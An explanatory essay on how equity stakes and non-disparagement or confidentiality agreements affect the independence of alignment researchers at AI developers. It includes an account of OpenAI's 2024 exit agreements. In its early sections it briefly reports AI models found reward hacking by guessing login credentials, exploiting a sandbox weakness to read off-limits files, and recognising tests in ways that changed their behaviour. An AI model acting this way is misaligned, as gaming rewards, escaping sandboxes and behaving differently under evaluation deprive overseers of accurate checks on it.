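# Equity stakes, non-disparagement agreements and the independence of alignment researchers employed by AI developers

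## What does independence mean for a researcher employed by an AI developer?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They employ alignment researchers, who try to get an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. These researchers also judge how well this work is going, and governments, journalists and customers rely on their judgments because few outsiders have the means to form their own. Yet many of these researchers own part of the company whose models they judge, and they work under contracts that limit what they may tell others.

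If researchers employed by AI developers announced that alignment was solved, outsiders would have less evidence for judging the claim than they have now, and would depend more heavily on the researchers' word. The judgments that developers publish today are much narrower, typically that present models, with present safeguards, carry a low risk of catastrophe. A claim that alignment was solved would also have to hold for later, more capable systems and for work that no human can check.

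### Why the expertise sits inside a few companies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a single model, shows what alignment researchers do. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and the tests it went through.) The researchers looked for lying, attempts to escape the sandbox (the sealed-off computing environment where a test runs), and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in its grading). Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand. They generated tens of thousands more for targeted tests, examined the model's internal activity as well as its text, and screened records of its training.

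That last step revealed that a few training tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related reward hacking had then appeared on tasks outside the training set. Anthropic audited every task of that type and removed the faulty ones from future training. A member of the public might have noticed odd behaviour in the finished model but could hardly have traced it to its cause, because the training tasks and half-trained versions of the model never leave the company.

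Cost is also a barrier for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that models of this kind take large amounts of data and computing power to produce. A university group therefore can't simply train its own and compare. Developers also keep some models internal. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Until then the public couldn't judge whether Model 2 was aligned, because it didn't know the model existed.

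Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, describe "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommend a "trust but verify" approach. Their recommendations include independent checks of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger at an organisation where they work or have worked).

### What staff publish, and who approves it

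The alignment assessment in the September system card is almost fifty pages long. Few people read all of it, and most see only a sentence in a launch announcement. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, it told customers that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model, and referred them to the system card for the rest.

A system card deals with one new model, while a risk report covers all of a company's models and safeguards and ends with an overall estimate of danger. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, under their own names, with two named colleagues as internal reviewers. They judged the risk that the company's models would, of their own accord, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low, though not fully negligible. In a later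 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August 2026 the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after a run of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The official estimate got worse over ten months, and the company published it each time, which is some evidence in favour of the process. Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that, for eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered contractor chats. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), thought this more serious than the new misalignment rating. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had started out sceptical of such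 reports but came round to them, on the presumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", and any outsider has to presume something similar.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, sets out who writes and approves the company's risk reports. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft, then colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who give final approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with powers over the company's governance, normally see the report after that. Their explicit approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The company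 may redact the public version for reasons of law, trade secrecy, public safety or privacy, but must disclose that each redaction exists.

Readers therefore see a staff judgment that two executives were willing to sign. If the drafters privately thought the risk was somewhat higher than the final wording suggests, the public version might not show it. However, the board and the trust receive the internal comments along with the report, and at least 200 employees see the full text, any of whom could object if the published version were misleading. The same officer also approves decisions to release a model based on the risk assessment, and so in effect endorses the system card as well.

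Anthropic's procedure is easier to describe than its rivals' because Anthropic has written down more of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. The paper found that most companies used phrases like "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score was zero on whether the company had a dedicated executive for risk.

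Employers have less control over research papers and personal statements. A paper that uses unpublished results needs the employer's consent, since those results belong to the employer. A blog post or interview that uses only public information may not need anyone's consent, unless the company has a rule about talking to the press, but the author's manager can still read it. Such statements come closest to what an individual researcher thinks, though they also tend to include the least evidence.

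Who writes a safety assessment matters more because much of the work is judgment rather than measurement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report that month rated the danger from automated research as very low. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, examined the argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This criticism concerned the reasoning and left open whether the risk was in fact low. Still, competent people had looked at much the same material and disagreed about how much it showed.

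### Shares and contracts

Developers commonly pay researchers partly in equity, a share in the company's value. This equity vests, meaning that it becomes the employee's own on a set schedule. If a developer promises a new researcher 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years and she leaves after two, she keeps 2,000 and loses the rest.

A researcher who owns shares in a private company can't sell them on a stock exchange. She usually has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their equity. While she waits, her savings rise and fall with the company's prospects, even if she no longer works there.

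People often confuse two kinds of contract that limit what a researcher may say. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal an employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even if the criticism is true or based on public information.

A former Anthropic researcher might read in the September system card that outside evaluators, not the company's own tests, caught several recent incidents. She might then quote this in a blog post and add that the company is releasing models faster than it can test them. A confidentiality agreement would allow the post, because the facts are already on the company's website. A non-disparagement agreement would forbid it because it criticizes the company, even though every fact in it is public. If she instead praised the company for running an unpublished test, she would breach the confidentiality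 agreement but not the non-disparagement agreement.

Most companies with secrets use confidentiality agreements, and AI developers also have a safety reason to use them, since some of what their staff know would help people build weapons. Non-disparagement agreements are harder to defend on these grounds. Anthropic now promises not to impose them in a way that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, departing staff who would not agree to non-disparagement could lose equity that had already vested.

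### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call an expert independent may be referring to the expert's finances, freedom to talk, or sources of evidence. An expert can easily be independent in one of these respects but not in the others.

Researchers are financially independent when none of their pay or wealth depends on what they conclude. An expert without this independence has a conflict of interest, a personal stake that could sway a judgment others trust them to make. Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its risk reports forbid both the reviewing organisation and the individual reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and reviewers may not share a home with anyone who works there. An employee with shares would not meet that standard but could still be right. Employees traced the credential guessing to faulty training tasks, and it is hard to see who else could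 have done it.

A person can pass the financial test and still have little independence in other respects. For example, a civil servant who tests unreleased models for a government institute may own no shares in any AI company. But if her findings must stay inside the government, she cannot warn anyone outside it. And if she runs the developer's own tests on the developer's computers, a flaw in those tests will mislead her just as it misled the company's staff.

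Freedom to speak means being able to state a doubt publicly without breaching a contract or risking one's job. A researcher who has left a developer, signed no non-disparagement agreement and doesn't want to work in the industry again has much of this freedom, except to reveal the company's secrets. But most of his savings may still be in the company's shares, and everything he knows about its models may come from the team he left. So he may still share his former colleagues' views, even though he is free to disagree with them publicly.

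Evidential independence, the least familiar of the three, is the degree to which one expert's errors are unconnected with another's, so that their agreement adds information. If a researcher at a rival developer invents her own method for detecting deception, tests it on her company's models and concludes that alignment is solved, she has not simply copied someone else's mistake. But she may own shares that would rise sharply in value if the public believed her, and her employer may have to approve every public remark she makes about safety.

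The September system card gives a small example of the value of separate evidence. An outside partner noticed the new model exploiting a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then found that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had not caught it, so having more honest people read the internal results would not have helped.

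This kind of independence comes in degrees. For its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) used drafts that Anthropic supplied, including the unredacted version, and its 2026 review also drew on non-public material from the company. Much of METR's evidence therefore came from Anthropic, but METR did its own reasoning, which was enough to produce a disagreement. That reasoning alone could not have exposed a faulty measurement that Anthropic had reported in good faith.

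Readers with no access at all are worse placed. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, reports on evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this affected something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An unpaid critic who is entirely free to publish may still be unable to supply that estimate.

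The same limit applies when many insiders agree. If a hundred employees said that alignment was solved but all of them had relied on the same internal assessment, their statements would be closer to one opinion than to a hundred, even if they had all sold their shares first.

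## How does pay in company equity bear on what a researcher says?

Anthropic went public in November 2026, but many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

A researcher who holds equity in her employer may keep quiet about a doubt because she could be dismissed before the rest of her equity vests. She may also fear that voicing the doubt would lower the share price. That is the most obvious pressure, but for one researcher with one doubt it is probably the weakest, because she would lose much more if she were dismissed. Equity can also affect who works at a company and what they come to believe.

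### What staff own

An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share later if they meet certain conditions, such as staying in the job. An Anthropic employee may hold options, restricted stock units, ordinary shares or a mix, according to Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for the company's staff.

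OpenAI used to pay its staff in profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of its future profits. The company kept a right to buy these units back, and its exit agreements put even vested units at risk. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent, Alphabet, which has long been publicly traded and earns most of its money from advertising, so their wealth depends less on what the public thinks of one AI model. But Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, so a Google DeepMind researcher with Alphabet shares also has a small financial interest in a competitor's reputation.

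The value of these companies has risen fast. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in 2025 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026). By June Anthropic had reached $965 billion, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Ignoring the effect of newly issued shares, a grant worth $1.2 million at the 2025 valuation would have been worth almost $10 million at that price.

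Options magnify such gains, because the employee still pays the old price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported from the company's filings that its employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, an average option was worth about $80.

Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the staff's combined equity at $232 billion. Early employees own so much of this that the average, nearly $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, is misleading. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, counted at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. Cameron quotes an outside estimate that 600 people have more than $100 million and up to 2,800 have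 more than $10 million. The median employee would then have something like $10 million, although these figures are rough and may include some people who have left.

Much of this equity has yet to vest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that nothing vests there in the first six months and that he left two months before reaching that point (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Companies usually make new grants to staff who stay, so long-serving employees tend to hold large amounts of both vested and unvested equity.

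### What one critical post could cost

Suppose a researcher with $4 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested shares is considering publishing a post arguing that her employer's method for detecting deception doesn't work. Assume the post would lower the company's value by 0.1%. This probably exaggerates the effect, since a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose $1.5 billion. The researcher would lose $4,000 on her vested shares and, on paper, $6,000 on the unvested ones.

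Now suppose the post would also raise the chance of her dismissal by 5 percentage points. She loses the $6 million if the company dismisses her, so this risk adds an expected loss of $300,000. That is 75 times the loss on her vested shares and 30 times the loss on all her shares.

The two losses differ so much because she alone bears the loss from dismissal, while all the shareholders share the loss from a lower price and she owns only about one part in 150,000 of the company. The $4,000 is also tiny compared with ordinary movements in the share price. Anthropic's stock fell by 8.5% on its second day of trading, which would have taken $340,000 off the value of her vested shares.

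The figure of 5 percentage points is an assumption, and different assumptions give smaller losses:

| Assumption | Expected loss from the risk of dismissal |
|---|---|
| As above | $300,000 |
| The chance of dismissal rises by only 1 percentage point | $60,000 |
| She meant to leave in a year anyway, when $2 million more would have vested | $100,000 |
| A rival would give her $5 million in new equity | $50,000 |

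Each of these is still at least five times the $10,000 she would lose through the share price. The two would be equal only if the post raised the chance of dismissal by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

Hardly anyone outside a company can know how much a critical post raises the risk of dismissal. The researcher doesn't know either, and she may overestimate it. Even if an employer has never punished a critic and never would, staff can keep quiet because they aren't sure of that. No threat is needed if the researcher has $6 million that depends on her manager's goodwill, or if she believes it does.

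The share price matters more when many researchers speak together. If a company's whole alignment team announced that alignment was solved, and the company's valuation rose by 10% as a result, the researcher in the example would gain $1 million on paper. Such a claim would have much more commercial value than one employee's doubt about one method. The researcher's own signature might make little difference to an announcement with a hundred names on it, but she would still have a clear financial reason to hope that the announcement was true.

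It is harder to say how bad news affects the share price, because a warning that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. Some people suspect that developers exaggerate danger for this reason. The document that Anthropic filed for investors in October, when it went public, doesn't fit this suspicion very well. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing played the danger down quite a lot. If he is right, the company did not expect frightening language to attract buyers.

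The share price and the threat of forfeiting equity both influence what a researcher says. She can still believe that a method fails but stay silent because she decides that saying so would cost her too much money.

### Who decides when she can sell

While a company is private, it usually decides when to hold a tender offer, how many shares staff may sell and who may take part. Former employees depend on these decisions as much as current ones do. Employees sometimes have other ways to sell. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* mentions Anthropic employees who had sold some of their shares privately to investors, but companies often reserve the right to block such sales.

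A company that can exclude particular people from a tender offer can put pressure on them even after they resign. Dismissal can take away only a researcher's unvested equity, whereas exclusion from tender offers can prevent her from selling even her vested shares for as long as the company stays private. Like the threat of forfeiture, the threat of exclusion influences what she says without changing what she believes.

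A public offering weakens this hold, though not immediately. Most of Anthropic's shareholders agreed to a lock-up, a period after the offering during which they may not sell freely. Canelakes reported that it lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the seven co-founders, with earlier release possible after certain financial results. Dina reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. If the 10% applied to vested shares, the researcher in the example could have sold about $400,000 worth at the offering price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists further dates, 27 to 76 days after the prospectus, when more of the restricted shares could become available for sale.

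A lock-up of this kind threatens critics much less than an unpredictable tender offer does, because it applies to loyal and disloyal staff alike. It mainly keeps everyone exposed to the share price for longer. Once it ends, a former employee can sell anonymously on the exchange, and her old employer can't exclude her.

Current employees will still face limits on when they can sell their shares. Companies commonly let staff trade only during certain windows, and the law forbids them to sell while they know something important about the company that the public doesn't. A researcher who has just found a serious flaw in the safety tests may therefore have to keep her shares until the company discloses the flaw, and if the price then falls, she loses money along with the other shareholders.

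Anthropic considered requiring rank-and-file staff to sell through preset trading plans, which fix the timing or price of sales in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Such plans help free speech because a manager can't reward loyalty with permission to sell. However, they also give a researcher with a large sale due next month a reason to hope that any bad news comes out after the sale.

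### Who stays, and what they come to believe

Equity can shift the balance of opinion at a company even if every employee says what she thinks. Someone who expects governments to halt the most advanced AI work, or expects the company to cause a disaster, should put little value on its shares. Optimists are therefore more likely than pessimists to accept an offer that consists mostly of shares. People who lose faith in the company after joining are also more likely to leave.

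Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 alignment researchers think its approach will fail. Each year 20% of these doubters leave, compared with 5% of their colleagues. After three years about 15 doubters and 60 others remain, and the doubters' share of the team has fallen from 30% to 20%. If the company has filled the vacancies with people who hold the majority view, doubters make up 15% of the team. An outsider who surveyed the team at the start and the end might think the evidence had become more reassuring, although nobody had changed their mind.

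Unvested equity, however, gives doubters a reason to stay until their next shares vest, so it slows their departure while also discouraging them from speaking out. A company with a reputation for caution may also attract people who are unusually worried about AI. And equity selects for optimism about the company's value, which some people hold while being quite unsure that humanity will survive the technology.

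The hardest effect to detect is a gradual change in what a researcher finds believable. A researcher who has spent five years at a developer has her savings there, and probably many of her friends and most of her professional reputation. She may never lie, but she might check an alarming result three times and a reassuring one only once, or find that an objection which troubled her when she joined now seems naive. Her change of mind may be justified, since five years of working with the models should have taught her something. But experiments in other professions have found that a stake in the answer can bias people who are trying to be fair, so being honest does not protect her from this bias.

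Selection changes which beliefs are present in the company, and gradual change alters individuals' beliefs, so neither leaves a hidden opinion to uncover. A secret ballot of staff would reveal doubts they had kept quiet for fear of losing their equity, but not the doubts of people who had already left or doubts that had faded over the years.

The end of Anthropic's lock-up may provide a partial test of whether equity keeps researchers quiet. By the middle of 2027, many long-serving employees should be able to sell large holdings, and an expected loss of $300,000 matters less to someone with $40 million in cash. If a number of them then voice doubts that they admit to having had for years, money probably helped keep them quiet. If few do, the result will be harder to interpret, because they may have had no serious doubts or may fear losing their friends and influence more than their shares.

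### Shares that staff have promised to charity

Some staff respond that they are giving the money away. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its equity donation programme, according to Canelakes. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. Few people outside the company make comparable sacrifices, and it would be unfair to treat someone who has pledged most of her shares as if she were working only for personal gain.

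Pledging shares to charity reduces what a researcher personally stands to lose if the share price falls. She still has a stake in the price, though, because people who give millions of dollars to a cause usually care how much it receives. With a three-for-one match, a pledge of $1 million in shares sends $4 million in shares to charity. If the price then falls by 10%, the charity loses $400,000, compared with the $100,000 she would have lost without the pledge.

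The same goes for forfeiture. Suppose the researcher in the example has pledged half of her unvested shares to charity, and the company will match them three for one only if they vest. Dismissal would now cost her $3 million and the charity $12 million. If her post raises the chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points, her expected loss is $150,000 and the charity's is $600,000. Before the pledge, her expected loss was $300,000 and the charity's was zero.

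Whether the pledge makes her more or less likely to speak depends on how much she cares about the charity's loss. Most people care more about their own money, so the pledge probably makes them more likely to speak. But a researcher who would be ashamed to keep quiet for the sake of her own fortune might feel much less shame if the money were going to save children from malaria, so the people with the most generous motives may find it easiest to justify staying silent.

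The sums are large enough for this to matter. Canelakes cites an estimate that the charitable commitments of Anthropic and its staff were worth about $156 billion early on the first day of trading, at $95 a share. By the close of the third day, they were worth about $144 billion. A pledge would remove the stake entirely only if the charity received the shares and sold them, and most staff cannot give away the bulk of their shares until the lock-up ends. Staff who give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors recommend grants later, may leave the shares there even longer.

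Anthropic's seven co-founders, including the well-known alignment researcher Chris Olah, have promised to give away 80% of their equity. They repeated the promise in the October 2026 filing, but the company described the pledges there as voluntary and revocable, and they are not legally binding (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Each founder owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so a founder who kept the promise in full would still have about $4 billion.

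The founders' pledge matters to other staff mainly because the founders run the company that could dismiss them. A chief executive who means to give away most of his fortune has less to gain personally from a critic's silence, but he would keep his power. The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and Sataua explains that each founder can keep a say in how those votes are cast after giving away 98% of their ordinary shares. The pledge also does not protect an employee's own unvested equity.

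Anthropic accepts that money can compromise oversight. In its October filing, *Form S-1* (2026), the company says it intends the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, to consist of "financially disinterested trustees". It cannot easily hold the researchers who draft its risk reports to the same standard while it competes for them by offering equity. The filing also creates a class of stock that gives employees a vote on limited matters but no claim on profits. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If so, people with a great deal of Anthropic stock can overrule trustees whom the company chose partly because they had no financial interest in it.

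### Outside offers and the fear of catastrophe

Another reply, that good alignment researchers can easily find work elsewhere, is fair for salary but weaker for unvested equity. A rival might hire the researcher in the example the day after her dismissal, and might even admire her for speaking up, but it would base its offer on what she is worth now. The value of her unvested shares also reflects how much the price has risen since the company granted them. If she received her grant when Anthropic was worth $183 billion, her $6 million of unvested shares were worth about $730,000 at the time, and no competitor has to compensate her for that lucky gain.

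The reply works best for someone who joined recently, when the share price was close to today's. It works least well for employees who have been there for several years and still have old grants to vest, and they are likely to know the most about the company. A researcher who moved to another developer would also receive new equity there. She would be freer to criticise her old employer but would have a new stake in the success of AI companies generally, and all of them might rise in value if people believed that alignment was solved.

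Some people argue that alignment researchers have the best possible reason to be honest, because if AI kills everyone, they and their families will die and their shares will be worthless. A tobacco company's scientist could choose not to smoke, but an alignment researcher could not opt out of such a catastrophe.

This gives a researcher a strong reason to want to know the truth but a much weaker selfish reason to publish it, because one post will rarely change the odds by much. If she values her own survival at $100 million, ten times her whole holding, and the post has an expected cost of $300,000, publishing it is in her own interest only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points, which very few posts could do.

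The calculation changes if she cares about other people. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, and many people would give up $300,000 for that. Many alignment researchers chose the field because they worry about everyone's survival, so the argument is worth taking seriously. But it holds only if she still sees the danger. If years at the company have persuaded her that catastrophe is very unlikely, she will see little need to warn anyone.

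She may also decide that she can do more to prevent a catastrophe by keeping her job, where she can argue for better tests and perhaps delay a bad release. She could well be right, but staying also lets her keep her $6 million.

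## What did OpenAI's exit agreements require, and what happened when they became public?

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, posted a friendly farewell. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and waited several days before explaining that he thought the company had moved away from a culture of safety. Other safety staff had left over the previous months, and hardly any had publicly explained why. Outsiders guessed at reasons ranging from boardroom politics to a secret and dangerous project.

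On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them to reveal its existence or to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

People in the technology industry think of vested equity as pay they have already received, and at OpenAI it was often worth millions of dollars.

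### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, left in 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than people.

In an online discussion about whether charitable funders should reward him, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. When asked to clarify, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family would have kept about $350,000.

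He explained that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still limited him. He could tell the public that he no longer trusted the company, but he could not necessarily describe the internal events that had changed his mind.

Someone else in the discussion wondered whether he could have done more good by signing and donating the money. One person replied that a promise not to criticise a leading developer should probably disqualify someone from leadership and policy jobs in AI safety, so refusing had kept valuable work open to him.

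Piper reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity, whereas OpenAI maintains that it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both accounts may be accurate. Departing employees had 60 days to sign the exit agreement, and his deadline may not have passed by mid-May, when OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel equity. He probably kept his equity. But when he refused to sign, he expected to lose it, so his refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about the company.

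### What the documents contained

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources inside the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Four days later Vox published a second report by Piper, along with some of the documents.

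OpenAI managed its staff's equity through a holding company, Aestas. Its rules said that people who left would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past grievances, so a new employee who read the rules carefully might have seen nothing alarming in them. The release that OpenAI presented on departure was a much longer contract, which added a ban on criticizing the company, a ban on mentioning the agreement, and promises not to recruit OpenAI's staff or interfere with its business relationships.

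Employers usually offer severance pay in exchange for promises like these, but OpenAI offered departing employees only the units those employees had already earned.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses of the exit agreements. Signers promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. If a former researcher's critical article led a customer to cancel a $20 million contract, OpenAI could in principle have tried to recover $20 million from her.

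The secrecy clause applied only to people who signed, so the former employees who could still reveal the terms were mostly those who had risked their equity by refusing. The secrecy also kept many current employees from learning what they would have to sign when they left.

OpenAI didn't always allow the full 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. One of the departing employees asked for another week to study them and the other asked for two, and the company's representatives pushed back. They told the one who wanted two weeks that refusing to sign could affect the person's equity, and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

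Most people gave in, but one held out and found a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents with a different threat. If he refused to sign, he would keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale the company arranged.

While OpenAI stayed private, being excluded from sales of equity was nearly as bad for him as having his equity cancelled. Yet the company could exclude him from every sale and still truthfully say that it had never taken his equity back.

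The holding company's documents also let OpenAI decide at its "sole and absolute discretion" who could take part in tender offers, and reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. A promise to give up one of these powers therefore did little to reassure former staff while OpenAI kept the others.

### What the executives knew

Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, thirteen months before he apologised. The documents contained the 60-day rule, which he said he hadn't known about. Piper noted that all three signatures on the signature page were his.

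Altman's signatures show that he was formally responsible for the rule and could have found out about it at any time. They don't prove that he knew, because chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading them. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

The other executives' role is harder to attribute to inattention. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had both signed a separation letter that told departing employees, in one plain sentence, to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement with the ban on criticism.

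Company representatives had also been citing the threat in emails to departing employees that spring, and told one of them that it applied to everyone. The people who handled departures understood the rule, whatever Altman knew.

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Todor Markov, then a researcher at OpenAI, later said in a court declaration that Altman had denied all knowledge of the clause at an all-hands meeting shortly before Vox published the documents. Markov concluded that Altman "had directly lied to employees", Futurism reported.

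Markov made the declaration in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked a judge for permission to contribute to Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). By then he worked at Anthropic, a competitor. His account is first-hand evidence of what Altman told the staff, but in judging whether Altman was lying, he seems to have relied on the same signatures that everyone else could see.

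### Whom the release left out

On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the promises they had made. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported one exception, for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

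In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Piper wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post that the people with mutual agreements included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, guessed that only those founders and perhaps a handful of other senior people had them. The exception was therefore narrow, but it may have covered some of the people who knew OpenAI best, including the heads of one of its main competitors.

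Piper also found that the release email didn't always reach people who had signed before 2019, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit and staff had no equity for it to threaten. Those she knew of could still get a release by writing to the personnel department.

In one version of its emails, OpenAI stated that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. In another, it released the recipient only from the promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before she led METR, the outside organisation that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, received a narrow release of this kind. She pointed out that the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties, so she couldn't tell what legal force an email had.

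A narrow release also left the secrecy clause in force. One former employee wanted to acknowledge the release publicly, but realised that doing so would reveal the agreement's existence, which the clause still prohibited. The person kept quiet until OpenAI gave explicit permission.

None of this affected the confidentiality agreements that staff had signed when they joined. In June Kokotajlo helped organise a public letter in which current and former staff of AI developers asked for a "right to warn" about danger. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's specific accusations thin and pointed to a possible reason given in the letter itself, that their other agreements prevented them from saying more.

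### Control over share sales

The memo of 23 May protected people against cancellation of their units but did not settle who could sell them. Later that month a former employee wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from a tender offer or force them to sell their units. He had received no reply when CNBC published *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) on 11 June.

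OpenAI had held three tender offers since 2021, and former staff usually sold months after current staff did. In at least two of the three, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million. An employee with $8 million in vested units could have sold all of them, but only a quarter after leaving. Sellers also had to comply with all company policies, and OpenAI decided whether they did.

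A third group, people who had gone to work for competitors, could sell only to OpenAI or to buyers it had approved. OpenAI said the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer, and that in the past this had included financial data and unannounced deals with Microsoft. That is a sensible reason to keep competitors' employees in a separate sale, but it has no bearing on whether someone who refuses to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI should be able to sell at all.

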